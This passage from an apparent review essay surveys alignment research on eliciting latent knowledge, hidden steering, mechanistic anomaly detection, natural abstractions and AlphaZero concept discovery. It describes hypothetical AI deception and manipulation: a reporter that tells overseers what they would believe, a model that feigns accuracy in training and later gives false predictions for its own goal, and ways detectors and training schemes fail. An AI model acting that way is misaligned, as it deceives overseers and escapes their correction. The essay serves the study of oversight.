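A list a million times longer needs less than eight times as many events. A simple case gives Christiano's position some further support. If a person's conclusion depended on a simple majority of 9,600 such events, a 51% bias would produce the paperclip conclusion about 97.5% of the time. A bias strong enough to largely determine the conclusion would then also be about strong enough to detect.

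Getting the right candidate onto the list is harder. Each candidate needs a rule that specifies, for every event, which result favours it. No neuron has to fire more often than usual. If firing helps paperclips in one event and staying silent helps in the next, the raw record can contain equal numbers of each and look like tosses of a fair coin. Trying every rule doesn't help, because n events allow 2ⁿ rules, and one of them will fit perfectly whatever the record. For paperclips, the rule would have to come from the AI or from someone who understands the brain equally well. Christiano's example does assume an AI that understands the bias, so the AI's knowledge makes the suspicion testable and the statistics can then confirm it.

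The calculation also needs many events, so it cannot be done when a system can pick out the one event that determines a decision and steer only that event.

### One-off manipulation and slow harm

ARC's report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which superseded Christiano's argument in December 2021, discusses such cases. In one, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and tiny machines in his brain make him say 7. According to the report, an AI could acceptably explain this as randomness. But if a machine has replaced the part of Bob's brain that recalls facts, and makes him say that the capital of France is Paris, the AI would be plainly wrong to say that he answered from what he learned at school, because people's model of how Bob knows things is now false.

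The report acknowledges that the first kind of answer leaves a gap. Truthful answers in human terms would not distinguish noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people cannot model. Someone might exploit this with a virus that gradually changes a person's values and has few short-term symptoms.

The report's proposed defence is to compare possible futures. In its example, a brilliant marketer chooses a ten-second advertisement to increase the number of paperclips in the world. Five years later, a viewer decides to devote their time to making paperclips and can find nothing wrong with their reasoning. But beforehand, the viewer would have been indifferent between this advertisement and many others, and in almost all the futures where they saw a different one, they think the paperclip plan is a bad idea. The viewer can therefore distrust the future in which they favour the plan without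 knowing how the manipulation worked, or even that there was any.

The method uses imagined alternatives in place of repeated events, so it can work on something that happens only once. The AI must predict what would have happened under each alternative, including those open to an adversary. According to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, it is fairly plausible that this will remain an open problem even if AIs can be made to answer truthfully.

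Slow harms can reverse the comparison's result. For example, people might stay sane only in a certain kind of atmosphere, and small changes to it might drive them mad over many years. Most atmospheres an AI might consider would then lead to madness, so sanity would appear as the unusual result in the comparison. The report therefore adds a presumption in favour of conditions close to those in which people have always lived. It classes the remaining danger as a general hazard of rapid technological change, not an alignment problem.

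This case also limits Christiano's claim that a troublesome AI must be reasoning about long-term consequences. The claim is plausible when the AI is steering towards the harm, but the AI may never have predicted a harm that is only a side effect. For example, an AI could alter the air to keep some untracked chemical quantity constant without representing what the air will do to people in thirty years. Neither the AI nor its overseers would then have a prediction to translate.

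### Harm to the people who would judge it

If overseers score an AI's plans by how pleased future people will be, manipulating those people may be easier for the AI than serving them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* suggests having people from one possible future evaluate a different one, so that making a world's inhabitants easy to please does not raise that world's score. This works only if some of the futures contain judges who have not been manipulated. It fails if machines in everyone's neurons are already manipulating people today, because every possible future would then start with those machines in place.

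Deliberation may also fail without machines. In *decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano proposes that people let AI systems compete for resources on their behalf while they take their time deciding what they want. Wei Dai replied that people would probably lose more than half of the future's potential value by failing to deliberate well. Christiano guessed that they would lose about 10% to failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to ones that are harder to avoid.

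Wei Dai worried that standards of reasoning drift like fashions in clothing, and that competition had so far kept the better ones in use. Christiano saw little evidence that societies backslide permanently. He was more concerned that people would use AI to lock in a mistaken view before they had time to correct it. Both sets of numbers are guesses, but they matter here because the argument about hidden steering relies on later people to find what present people miss. On Wei Dai's estimate, those later people would be unreliable judges even if no AI had interfered with them.

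### Values that depend on new concepts

People may eventually care about things they don't yet have the concepts to understand. Deciding whether an alien form of life matters morally, for instance, might take concepts that nobody has yet. *Eliciting latent knowledge* handles this with a chain of delegation. A person looks at possible versions of themselves a day from now, checks ordinary things such as whether each has eaten and is unhurt, and chooses which one to trust. That version chooses a successor in the same way. After many steps, the chain reaches someone who understands the alien life and can say what should happen to it. The AI acts on its best prediction of that person's view.

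The method works only if the thing still exists when someone learns to value it. Wei Dai made a similar objection to *The strategy-stealing assumption*, arguing that people might discover their goals only after the useful resources were gone. Wei Dai then withdrew the objection because Christiano intended such schemes to be temporary, lasting perhaps a thousand years, during which most of the universe's resources would remain untouched.

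That answer protects distant galaxies better than it protects anything on Earth. A system could destroy something nearby that people would have come to value, without causing any effect that anyone now alive would recognise as a loss. Christiano might say that an AI instructed to preserve people's options would leave it alone. But the AI would do so only if it counted that thing as an option, and overseers who see the world only through the map c could not check whether it did.

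### When the AI does not track the outcome either

*Is ELK enough?*, an essay based on joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, questions whether the AI that people consult must know about the harm. It uses the ARC report's running example, in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault. People put their questions to one part of the system, the predictor, which forecasts what the cameras will show under each plan.

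Suppose a plan involves building a second AI that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor cannot foresee what the second AI will do, but it can predict that the cameras will keep showing a diamond, much as an ordinary chess player can predict losing to Magnus Carlsen without predicting any of his moves. A predictor that saves computation may then stop tracking the real diamond, since its forecasts no longer depend on it. If asked whether the diamond is in the vault, it would give an honest yes, even if the second AI had stolen it. Asking whether the plan creates an AI that could tamper with the cameras would expose the problem, but someone has to think to ask, and according to the essay there are probably many more cases like this.

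A commenter objected that an AI cannot betray anyone using information it lacks. The reply was that the predictor may lack the information while the planner, the part that chose the plan, has it. The essay's author later agreed that the difficulty arises when overseers have no access to the planner. The commenter preferred a design in which the planner, the predictor and the part that answers questions share most of their computation, so that the answering part can use any information the planner has. Christiano's claim that a scheming AI must reason about consequences still holds with this qualification, but it helps overseers only if they can access the planner's reasoning and translate it into terms they understand.

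## Position three: the AI's own knowledge has to be translated

An overseer may not have to guess what a system is steering, because a system that restores a variable needs some information about it. The eight-switch machine counts the switches before it acts, and the mouse in the scent example smells the scent.

A system's *latent knowledge* is what it represents about the world but does not show in its ordinary outputs. On the third view, a target that overseers do not track will usually be part of that knowledge, and their task is to extract it and translate it into human terms. This approach is more promising for target variables than for side effects, because a system does not need to represent a variable that it would not restore if it were disturbed.

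### Goals that lose their meaning

Early work on translation was about the goals people give an AI. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model with no atoms, the goal no longer refers to anything. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

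The proposed remedy maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, so that the agent can apply its old goal to the result. To choose the map, a program searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model be used in place of the other. It translates a state into the other model, predicts what an action would do there, translates the prediction back, and compares it with the first model's direct prediction. It does the same for the agent's predicted sensor readings and keeps the pair with the smallest total discrepancy.

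De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map the program found matched the old ends with the new ends, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. But the new middle square had no counterpart, and the map split it almost evenly between the two old inner squares (0.503 to 0.496). If the agent had wanted to stand on one of those, it would now count the middle square as about half a success, though nobody had decided that it should. The method also needs both models written out in full, and de Blanc says it is not practical for large ones.

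Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, asks how to write a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond can be defined as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others, but the programmers may not know what carbon is ultimately made of, and even if they do, they may not know how the AI's model represents it. In the entry's example, an agent can only consider universes made of classical atoms. When it sees evidence of nuclear physics, the simplest explanation it can consider is that a giant computer, built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what its camera shows. The agent then tries to make diamond outside the supposed simulation instead of in our universe.

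A commenter on the entry thought the difficulty came from the example itself, because nobody would write a real goal directly in a fixed ontology. An AI could learn what a word refers to from what it perceives, and keep doing so as its understanding of physics changed. Large neural networks do learn their concepts from data, which spares programmers from defining "diamond" by hand but leaves them with a model whose representations they did not design.

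John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that the difficulty is also on the human side. People want others to be happy, not just to look happy, including strangers they will never meet. The strangers' happiness is a variable in a person's model of the world that the person can never check. Someone might also care about the happiness of ghosts. An AI that tries to help can use the person's model, which may predict the world badly, or its own, in which the variable may not exist. The *pointers problem* is to find what, if anything, in the world or in another model corresponds to a variable in a person's model, and to say what "corresponds" means. Wentworth thinks some variables do have counterparts. Trees, for instance, form a repeating pattern that even an alien could recognise. The fourth position addresses how far this extends.

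De Blanc, Arbital and Wentworth all start with something people care about and look for what corresponds to it in another model. An overseer who suspects hidden steering has to start instead with a variable in the AI's model and look for a human description of it, which may not exist yet.

### The vault and the two reporters

ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* recast translation as a training problem. In its example, an AI operates the machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. People cannot follow what the AI does with the machinery, so they approve plans for which a predictor forecasts camera footage that looks good. Some of those plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and a predictor that forecasts the footage correctly in those cases must somehow represent the tampering.

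The report therefore adds a *reporter*, which shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The obvious way to train it is on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, in the hope that it stays honest in harder ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training.

The *direct translator* finds the relevant part of the predictor's model and converts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor keeps a record of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond in that record and reports its location using a place name people know. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the footage to infer what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that belief. When people can tell what happened, the two give the same answers. When a thief leaves no trace on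 camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. If people mislabel even a few training examples, the simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this. Suppose developers use an engineer's labels to train a model to say whether pieces of code are correct. A model that predicts correctness and a simulator, which predicts the engineer's opinion, behave identically until the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The theorem covers any training method that does not distinguish between models that perform equally well in training. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, such a method may produce a simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training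 that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally is a simulator.

The proof assumes that the AI and its developers share all their variables, so it does not cover *ontology mismatch*, where some facts in the AI's ontology have no counterpart in the human one. Honest answers are hard to guarantee even without this mismatch. The theorem does not rule out methods that examine how a model computes its answers as well as the answers themselves.

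### Two fixes and how they fail

*Eliciting latent knowledge* tests ideas through a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which the method would produce a dishonest reporter. One coherent failure, however unlikely, is enough to reject the method.

One proposal is to improve the labels by having AI assistants teach people enough to stage tampering that an ordinary viewer would miss. The people who staged it would know the right answers, so a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would do badly in training. The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates the best-informed person the training budget can produce. This reporter passes every test, then fails when the AI exploits something that even those people don't know, such as a physical effect that corrupts computer memory under conditions that look harmless. Training a network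 may uncover such effects with fewer resources than people would need to understand them. The report compares a system that predicts how proteins fold with one that could also explain why, which would probably take much more computation to train.

Under another proposal, developers could penalise a reporter for relying on late stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor works through events in order and produces the footage last. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but a human simulator has to wait for the footage, since a late clue, such as a ripped screen in front of the camera, could change a viewer's mind. The breaker responds with a scenario in which a thief first rigs the camera to keep showing the diamond, and only then decides whether to take it. What a viewer will believe is therefore settled before the diamond's fate is. A reporter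 that answers as soon as *either* is settled receives a smaller penalty than the translator, and it reports that the diamond is safe even if the thief then takes it.

ARC then invited other ideas, and its *ELK prize results* (2022) describes 197 proposals, 32 of which won prizes. One winner penalised sudden jumps in the answers. Suppose a thief covers the camera with a picture of the diamond, taking one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until the whole movement fits between two frames. Very little changes in the room from one attempt to the next, but at some point the human simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty would catch this if small changes in the world were also small changes inside the predictor. But a predictor might store its beliefs as a list of sentences, where adding the word "not" to one of them can greatly change what they describe, and then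 honest answers would jump as well.

### Questions that nobody can pose

Even a perfect solution would have limited use against an untracked target. *Eliciting latent knowledge* covers only *narrow* elicitation, which means getting answers to questions that already make sense to people and that anyone who understood the situation could answer clearly. The report acknowledges that there may be important events people have no way to ask about.

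In one of its examples, an AI that knows about viruses works for people who think miasma, or bad air, causes flu. If ten guests fall ill after a party in the way that these people attribute to miasma, the AI should say that miasma was present, without needing to mention viruses. It should not say this if someone poisoned the guests.

An untracked target poses the same problem as the virus. A direct translator attached to the eight-switch machine would correctly answer every question about the seven switches the observer can see, but the observer would not think to ask about parity. The observer could ask a catch-all question, such as whether the machine is keeping anything constant that is missing from the record. But the training scheme depends on examples that people can label with confidence, and nobody can label the answer to that question for a target they have never thought of. A truthful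 answer might also require a concept that the observer lacks, and narrow elicitation does not provide new concepts.

One request in the report avoids this problem. Overseers ask whether people look safe on camera because they are safe, as is usual, or for some other reason. They can ask this without knowing what the other reason might be. If there is one, the AI need not explain it, as long as it does not say that things happened in the usual way.

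### The glider example

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) next approach is meant to answer that question without relying on a reporter's output. *Finding gliders in the game of life* explains the approach using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between alive and dead at each step according to fixed rules. A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps.

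Some scientists do not know the rules and cannot see the grid. They have only two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal, each of which reports whether its own cell is alive. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of timesteps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of timesteps. It does so on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists suspect that something is travelling from A to B, and they call it a glider without knowing what it looks like.

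The scientists then train a model to reproduce the sensor readings, and it reproduces the A-B pattern too. Suppose the model fills a large grid at random, with a tenth of the cells alive, and applies the rules. The scientists can examine these steps, so they look for an argument based on them that predicts how often the A-B pattern should occur.

The simplest argument assumes that all cells are independent and wrongly gives 0.0001%. A better argument adds that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear by chance in the starting grid, and that an unobstructed glider will pass A and then reach B 100 steps later. This gives about 0.004%, which closes most of the gap between the first estimate and the true rate on a logarithmic scale. It is still less than half the true rate, partly because the argument leaves out gliders that form later. To judge a new A-B pattern, the scientists check whether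 the events in the argument took place. If a glider formed and met no obstacle, it caused the pattern. If not, the cause was coincidence or something else.

In this example a person could read the argument and recognise the glider. ARC wants a procedure that works without anyone understanding the argument, because an explanation of a network with trillions of parameters may be too long to read.

### Flagging outputs that arise for unusual reasons

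Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) applies the same idea to the vault. Overseers collect footage from cases where they know the diamond stayed put. An algorithm then identifies why the predictor expects the diamond to look the same from frame to frame. In a predictor that models physics, the reason might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the footage looks just as steady, but that explanation no longer holds, even for an atom-for-atom replica, because the original atoms did not stay where they were.

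*Mechanistic anomaly detection* means flagging outputs that a model produces for a different reason from the one that explains its outputs on trusted examples. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs instead, but a model may process a strange input through its usual mechanism or an ordinary-looking input through a new one.

Since a behaviour can have several causes, overseers need a rule for what counts as usual. In ARC's illustration, gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation between the sensors, and a rarer pattern called an acorn accounts for the other 0.01%. The scientists require an explanation to cover at least 99.9% of the correlation. They flag a new case if any explanation meets this standard without covering that case. An explanation that leaves out acorns meets the standard, so they flag any A-B pattern that an acorn caused.

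Flagging outputs that come from a new mechanism could help overseers catch a system that is steering something they have not named. If a system starts to steer something only after training, its outputs may look normal but come from a mechanism it did not use in training. In ARC's example, a model makes accurate predictions in training because it needs to survive, and later gives false ones to help bring about more paperclips. Overseers who saw a flag would know that something had changed, and could shut the system down and investigate without having thought of paperclips.

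The explanation itself could also expose the target. To an observer who cannot see one of the eight switches, the machine's flips look random. But any mechanistic explanation of how often they happen has to include the machine's count of all eight. Likewise, any explanation of how often the scent-following mouse reaches the cheese has to include its sense of smell. Somebody would still have to read the explanation to identify the target, and ARC designed its procedure so that nobody needs to read it.

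Both routes have a weakness when the target is unknown. The glider example starts with a surprising regularity. Snapshots of seven switches contain no such regularity, so observers who had only the snapshots would have nothing to explain. Anomaly detection starts with a set of trusted examples, which works for the vault because people know what it means for a diamond to be there. But nobody can certify that examples are free of a kind of steering they have never thought of. If the system was also steering the untracked variable in the trusted examples, that steering is part of the usual reason for its behaviour, and anomaly detection will not flag it.

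### False alarms

The method can also flag far too much. Suppose a rare pattern called a glider gun starts to fire gliders at sensor A. These are real gliders, but in the explanation from the training data, gliders form at random in the starting grid, so the procedure flags them. It detects anomalies, when the scientists wanted it to detect gliders. An AI that found a new and better way to keep a diamond safe could set off the same alarm. *Finding gliders in the game of life* suggests looking for the latest event that could have set off both sensors, which would identify the glider without its origin, but ARC was not sure that this would work.

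A worse problem is that every new case is unusual in some respect. Suppose a moth sits on the lens during one recording, which has almost never happened before. The explanation "when there is no moth on the lens, the diamond stays put and reflects light" covers nearly all the trusted footage but not the new recording. The search for an explanation that leaves out the new case therefore succeeds, and the recording is flagged even though the moth made no difference. Any recording with enough detail would be flagged for a similar reason.

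ARC hoped to exclude such explanations by noticing that the reasoning never uses the condition about the moth. This seems right for the moth example, but when a system has an alien ontology, overseers may not be able to judge for themselves which conditions matter. They would have to trust the formal definition of an explanation, which ARC was still working out.

### Tests on trained models

Researchers have tried simpler detectors on real networks without a theory of explanation. They built on earlier experiments with "quirky" language models, trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to use a faulty rule when it contained Bob. According to *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), simple classifiers in those experiments could often recover the right answer from activity in a model's middle layers, even when the model gave Bob's wrong answer.

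Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether a detector fitted only to Alice's kind of answer would flag a model's switch to Bob's rule. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, fitted detectors to the models' internal activity on easy questions, and tested the detectors on hard ones. The scores below are averages over many detectors. Each is the chance that a detector rates a random Bob case as more anomalous than a random Alice case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

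| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

No detector worked for every model and task. Llama had learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on the population questions, but the detectors did no better than chance there. The better detectors did about as well when Alice's and Bob's answers agreed as when they differed, so they were not just detecting wrong answers.

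The detectors may sometimes have been spotting names, though. In the original data every trusted example contained "Alice", so a detector could succeed by reacting to an unfamiliar name. When Johnston and colleagues used sixteen names of each kind and kept the test names separate, detection got worse or stayed the same on every task but one. This is the moth problem in a real network. Combining detectors may not help much, since most of those that used internal activity drew nearly the same distinctions.

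Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report better results with a method closer to ARC's question. They measure how well a small set of trusted examples accounts for a given output, and flag outputs that the examples can't account for. On a standard benchmark of image classifiers with *backdoors* (hidden responses to a trigger planted by an attacker), their method received an average rating of 0.93 over seven kinds of attack, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. A backdoor is much more distinct from normal behaviour than a goal that training has mixed into everything a model does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that current methods identify which features in a network are active, not which mechanisms are. Detection in that harder case requires a way to tell where one mechanism ends and another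 begins, though not a description of each one.

Other researchers have kept trying to train honest reporters. *Split Personality Training* (2026) gives a model a second persona that has access to its internal states and reports on them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under overseers of varying quality, tells it which kind it is facing, and then asks it to behave as it would for an ideal overseer. The model must extrapolate from the overseers it was trained under to an ideal one that nobody can supply. Friedl and colleagues' theorem implies that good behaviour in training cannot guarantee that this extrapolation will succeed.

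Experiments in this area usually check a model's answers against answers the researchers already know. *MechELK* (2026), for example, scores its method by how often the answer it extracts matches the known truth. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) uses models that the researchers trained to keep particular secrets, and concedes that ordinary conversation might have uncovered them. Such tests can show that a method recovers knowledge when someone knows what to ask for, but they give little indication of how well it would work on a variable that has no name.

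ARC has moved to a more basic problem. Christiano returned to lead it in 2026, and *Returning to ARC* describes his plan to find mechanistic explanations of how networks behave in training and use them to predict what the networks will do elsewhere. The plan rests on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour by training, which he puts at less than even odds. He notes that people currently have to run GPT-5.6 and count to learn how often it will solve a simple kind of maths problem, because nobody can work this out from its internals.

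Christiano still expects such explanations to let developers define training goals in terms of the causes of what they observe, as in the glider example. But the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has spent little time on that recently, because he thinks finding explanations at all will probably be the bottleneck. ARC has been running a public contest on estimating the behaviour of small networks with random weights, which have not learned anything and so contain no targets to find. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems can do the work better than its researchers, and thinks that if the approach fails, there is a good chance of finding out within a year.

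## Position four: capable systems will share most of our variables

Overseers would have much less to translate if AI systems mostly used variables that people already have. John Wentworth, who posed the pointers problem, expects this. According to his *natural abstraction hypothesis*, some summaries of the world are so useful that almost any capable learner will find them. For example, nobody can predict what a gas will do by following every molecule, but temperature and pressure are enough for most purposes, so any learner with limited memory would have reason to use them. If he is right, an AI's target would usually be something that people have a word for or could learn.

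The way babies learn words is some evidence for this position. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. That is far too few to pick out one meaning from everything the word could logically refer to, so babies must have narrowed down the candidates before they hear it. An old objection, associated with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, is that two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal workings. Wentworth and Lorell ask when a variable in one model can nevertheless be guaranteed to be recoverable from the other.

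### Natural latents

In their set-up, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the two parts with *latent variables*, quantities they infer rather than observe. Alice wants to be sure that her latent variable can be computed from Bob's, whichever he uses.

Suppose someone flips a bent coin 2,000 times, with X₁ the first thousand flips and X₂ the second thousand. The latent variable is the coin's bias, its chance of landing heads. It meets two conditions, the second only approximately:

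- *Mediation*: once you know the latent variable, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. If the first half contains 700 heads, you should expect about 700 in the second. But if you already knew that the bias was 0.7, the first half would add nothing. The bias *screens off* one half from the other.
- *Redundancy*: each part is enough on its own to determine the latent variable. A thousand flips usually give the bias to within about 0.03, so either half will do.

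A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's variables satisfy mediation, then Alice's variable is a function of Bob's. Each half of the flips reveals the bias, so the halves share that information. Bob's variables account for everything the halves share, so they must contain the bias too.

No weaker condition on Alice's variable would be enough. Bob could use all of the first thousand flips as his latent variable, or all of the second thousand, because either choice trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable can be computed from Bob's in both cases only if it can be recovered from either half alone, which is the redundancy condition.

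The theorem also holds approximately. In the paper's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, notes which side came up more often, and repeats this with another thousand flips. The two answers almost always match. Knowing the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first (a fair coin toss has one bit), nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's first answer. A direct calculation gives about 0.04, so the guarantee is loose but still informative.

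### What the theorem offers an overseer

If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, then by the theorem the AI's variables contain the person's natural latents. That would help someone who wants to tell an AI what a tree is. An overseer worried about hidden steering needs the reverse, that human variables contain the AI's target. That requires the target to be a natural latent, and it requires people to predict the two parts of the world as well as the AI does and to account for everything that connects those parts. These assumptions are demanding in the cases that matter here. For example, people with no concept of sickness, who take coughing for random noise, would not meet them, because they would not account for the fact that someone who coughs today is more likely to cough tomorrow.

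Even when the theorem applies, people may lack the relevant concept. If Bob's latent variable is the raw record of the first thousand flips, he could compute the coin's bias from it, but he may never have thought of bias. Similarly, Dennett's Martians could in principle compute every human goal but never think to do so.

Wentworth and Lorell give reasons to expect capable systems to use natural latents in practice. A natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for the connection between the parts, so it suits a system that can pass on only a little information. A system can also recover it from several places, which helps when inputs are unreliable. Both reasons are plausible, but Wentworth and Lorell offer them as intuitions, and some situations have no natural latent.

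### The case for alien ontologies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of optimism about AI alignment, wrote in 2022 that an AI's thinking is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth identifies this view as the main source of their disagreement. If natural abstraction fails, a faithful translation of a human concept might be too long to fit in the AI, and the mismatch would grow as AI systems became more capable. Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of catastrophe would be a reasonable estimate in such a world, and puts the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at about 10–20%.

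Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was more moderate. He said he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, since both AIs and people have to predict a world that contains electrons. He expected larger differences in concepts about possible actions, and the largest in concepts that depend on how the thinker itself works. For example, an AI might have no notion of "easy to understand" because it has nothing like effort. It might instead sort problems by how well they yield to seven different kinds of method. He also guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether training can point an AI at any intended goal. Wentworth doubted this because he was also pessimistic about that kind of training.

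Neither of them offers a measurement, but even the milder version is a problem for an overseer. A system could plausibly steer something about its own operation, such as some measure of how its processing is going. Yudkowsky expects human vocabulary to fit such variables worst, and agreeing with the system about electrons would not help an overseer track them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how much alienness would matter. He is responding to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems will acquire strange drives and pursue them catastrophically. Carlsmith notes that today's models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they have concepts such as honesty early in their development. Evolution, by contrast, could not have aimed human motivation directly at genetic fitness, because until recently people had no concept of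 it. Researchers often find recognisable concepts inside models, although Carlsmith warns of serious selection effects in that evidence.

Carlsmith still thinks it quite plausible that current systems' motivations would look very strange if people understood them properly, but he mainly argues that AI can be safe despite this. An AI that optimises the long-term future without correction would need almost exactly the right values, while one that follows instructions only has to reject opportunities to go rogue in the situations it actually meets, and its reasons need not be human ones. He compares such an AI to an image classifier, which can be reliable enough to use even though it makes some mistakes that no person would.

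On this view, an overseer could tolerate an untracked target if they could establish that the system would reliably refuse to deceive people or seize power in pursuit of it. But Carlsmith acknowledges that alien motivations make it harder to predict what a system will do in new situations, and he calls relying on them in AI systems smarter than people "extremely dangerous". His argument also barely covers systems that steer some unnoticed quantity without doing anything that looks like going rogue.

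### Chess concepts that people did not have

Language models are a poor test of natural abstraction because they learn from text that people wrote. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from its internal activity. This is good evidence for Wentworth's view, though chess is a small world whose rules both people and AlphaZero know completely.

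Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. Their first clue was that AlphaZero's games seemed to involve more such concepts than human games did. In one late layer of the network, activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, while activity on the same number of positions from human games spanned 7,857.

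To find individual concepts, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines it had considered and rejected. They searched for a direction in the network's activity (a weighted combination of its neurons) that was consistently stronger along the preferred line, or consistently weaker if the plan was to avoid something. They then filtered the results in two stages:

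1. They tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet know it, meaning that it chose the same move as the full version in fewer than a fifth of the test positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
2. They checked whether activity from AlphaZero's games accounted for the concept better than activity from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn the remaining concepts. The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

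| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25% correct to 47%. Performance improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The study was small and had no comparison group that studied unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and that the first round may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves.

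In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero would first move it elsewhere to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreat it to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and still come out ahead. Strong players know how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens, but AlphaZero combined these ideas in a new way. The researchers found it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for this concept had in common.

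The study is encouraging for overseers because the researchers found useful variables without knowing in advance what they were, and people could apparently learn to use them without having names for them. But it gives little evidence about how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The first filter kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, and the ones it removed may have been familiar, useless or too hard. Everyone also knew that AlphaZero was steering towards winning at chess, and the concepts were unfamiliar ways of doing that. An overseer looking for a hidden target would not know the goal.

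### Do different networks converge?

A broader test is whether networks trained in different ways represent things similarly. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that they do, and called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. One of their measures uses pictures with captions. For each picture, it takes the ten other pictures that a vision model represents most similarly and the ten other captions that a language model represents as closest to that picture's caption, then counts how many of these pictures and captions belong together. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

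Some of the apparent convergence may be an artefact of the measurements. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that certain similarity scores rise with a network's width even when two networks have nothing in common. Deeper networks also get higher scores if researchers compare every pair of layers and report the best match. The paper corrects for both effects by randomly shuffling which caption goes with which picture and measuring how far the real scores exceed the shuffled ones.

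They did this for 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. With centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of overall similarity, the correlation between the models' similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With a measure based on nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree about which things are close to each other, but not about how far apart they are.

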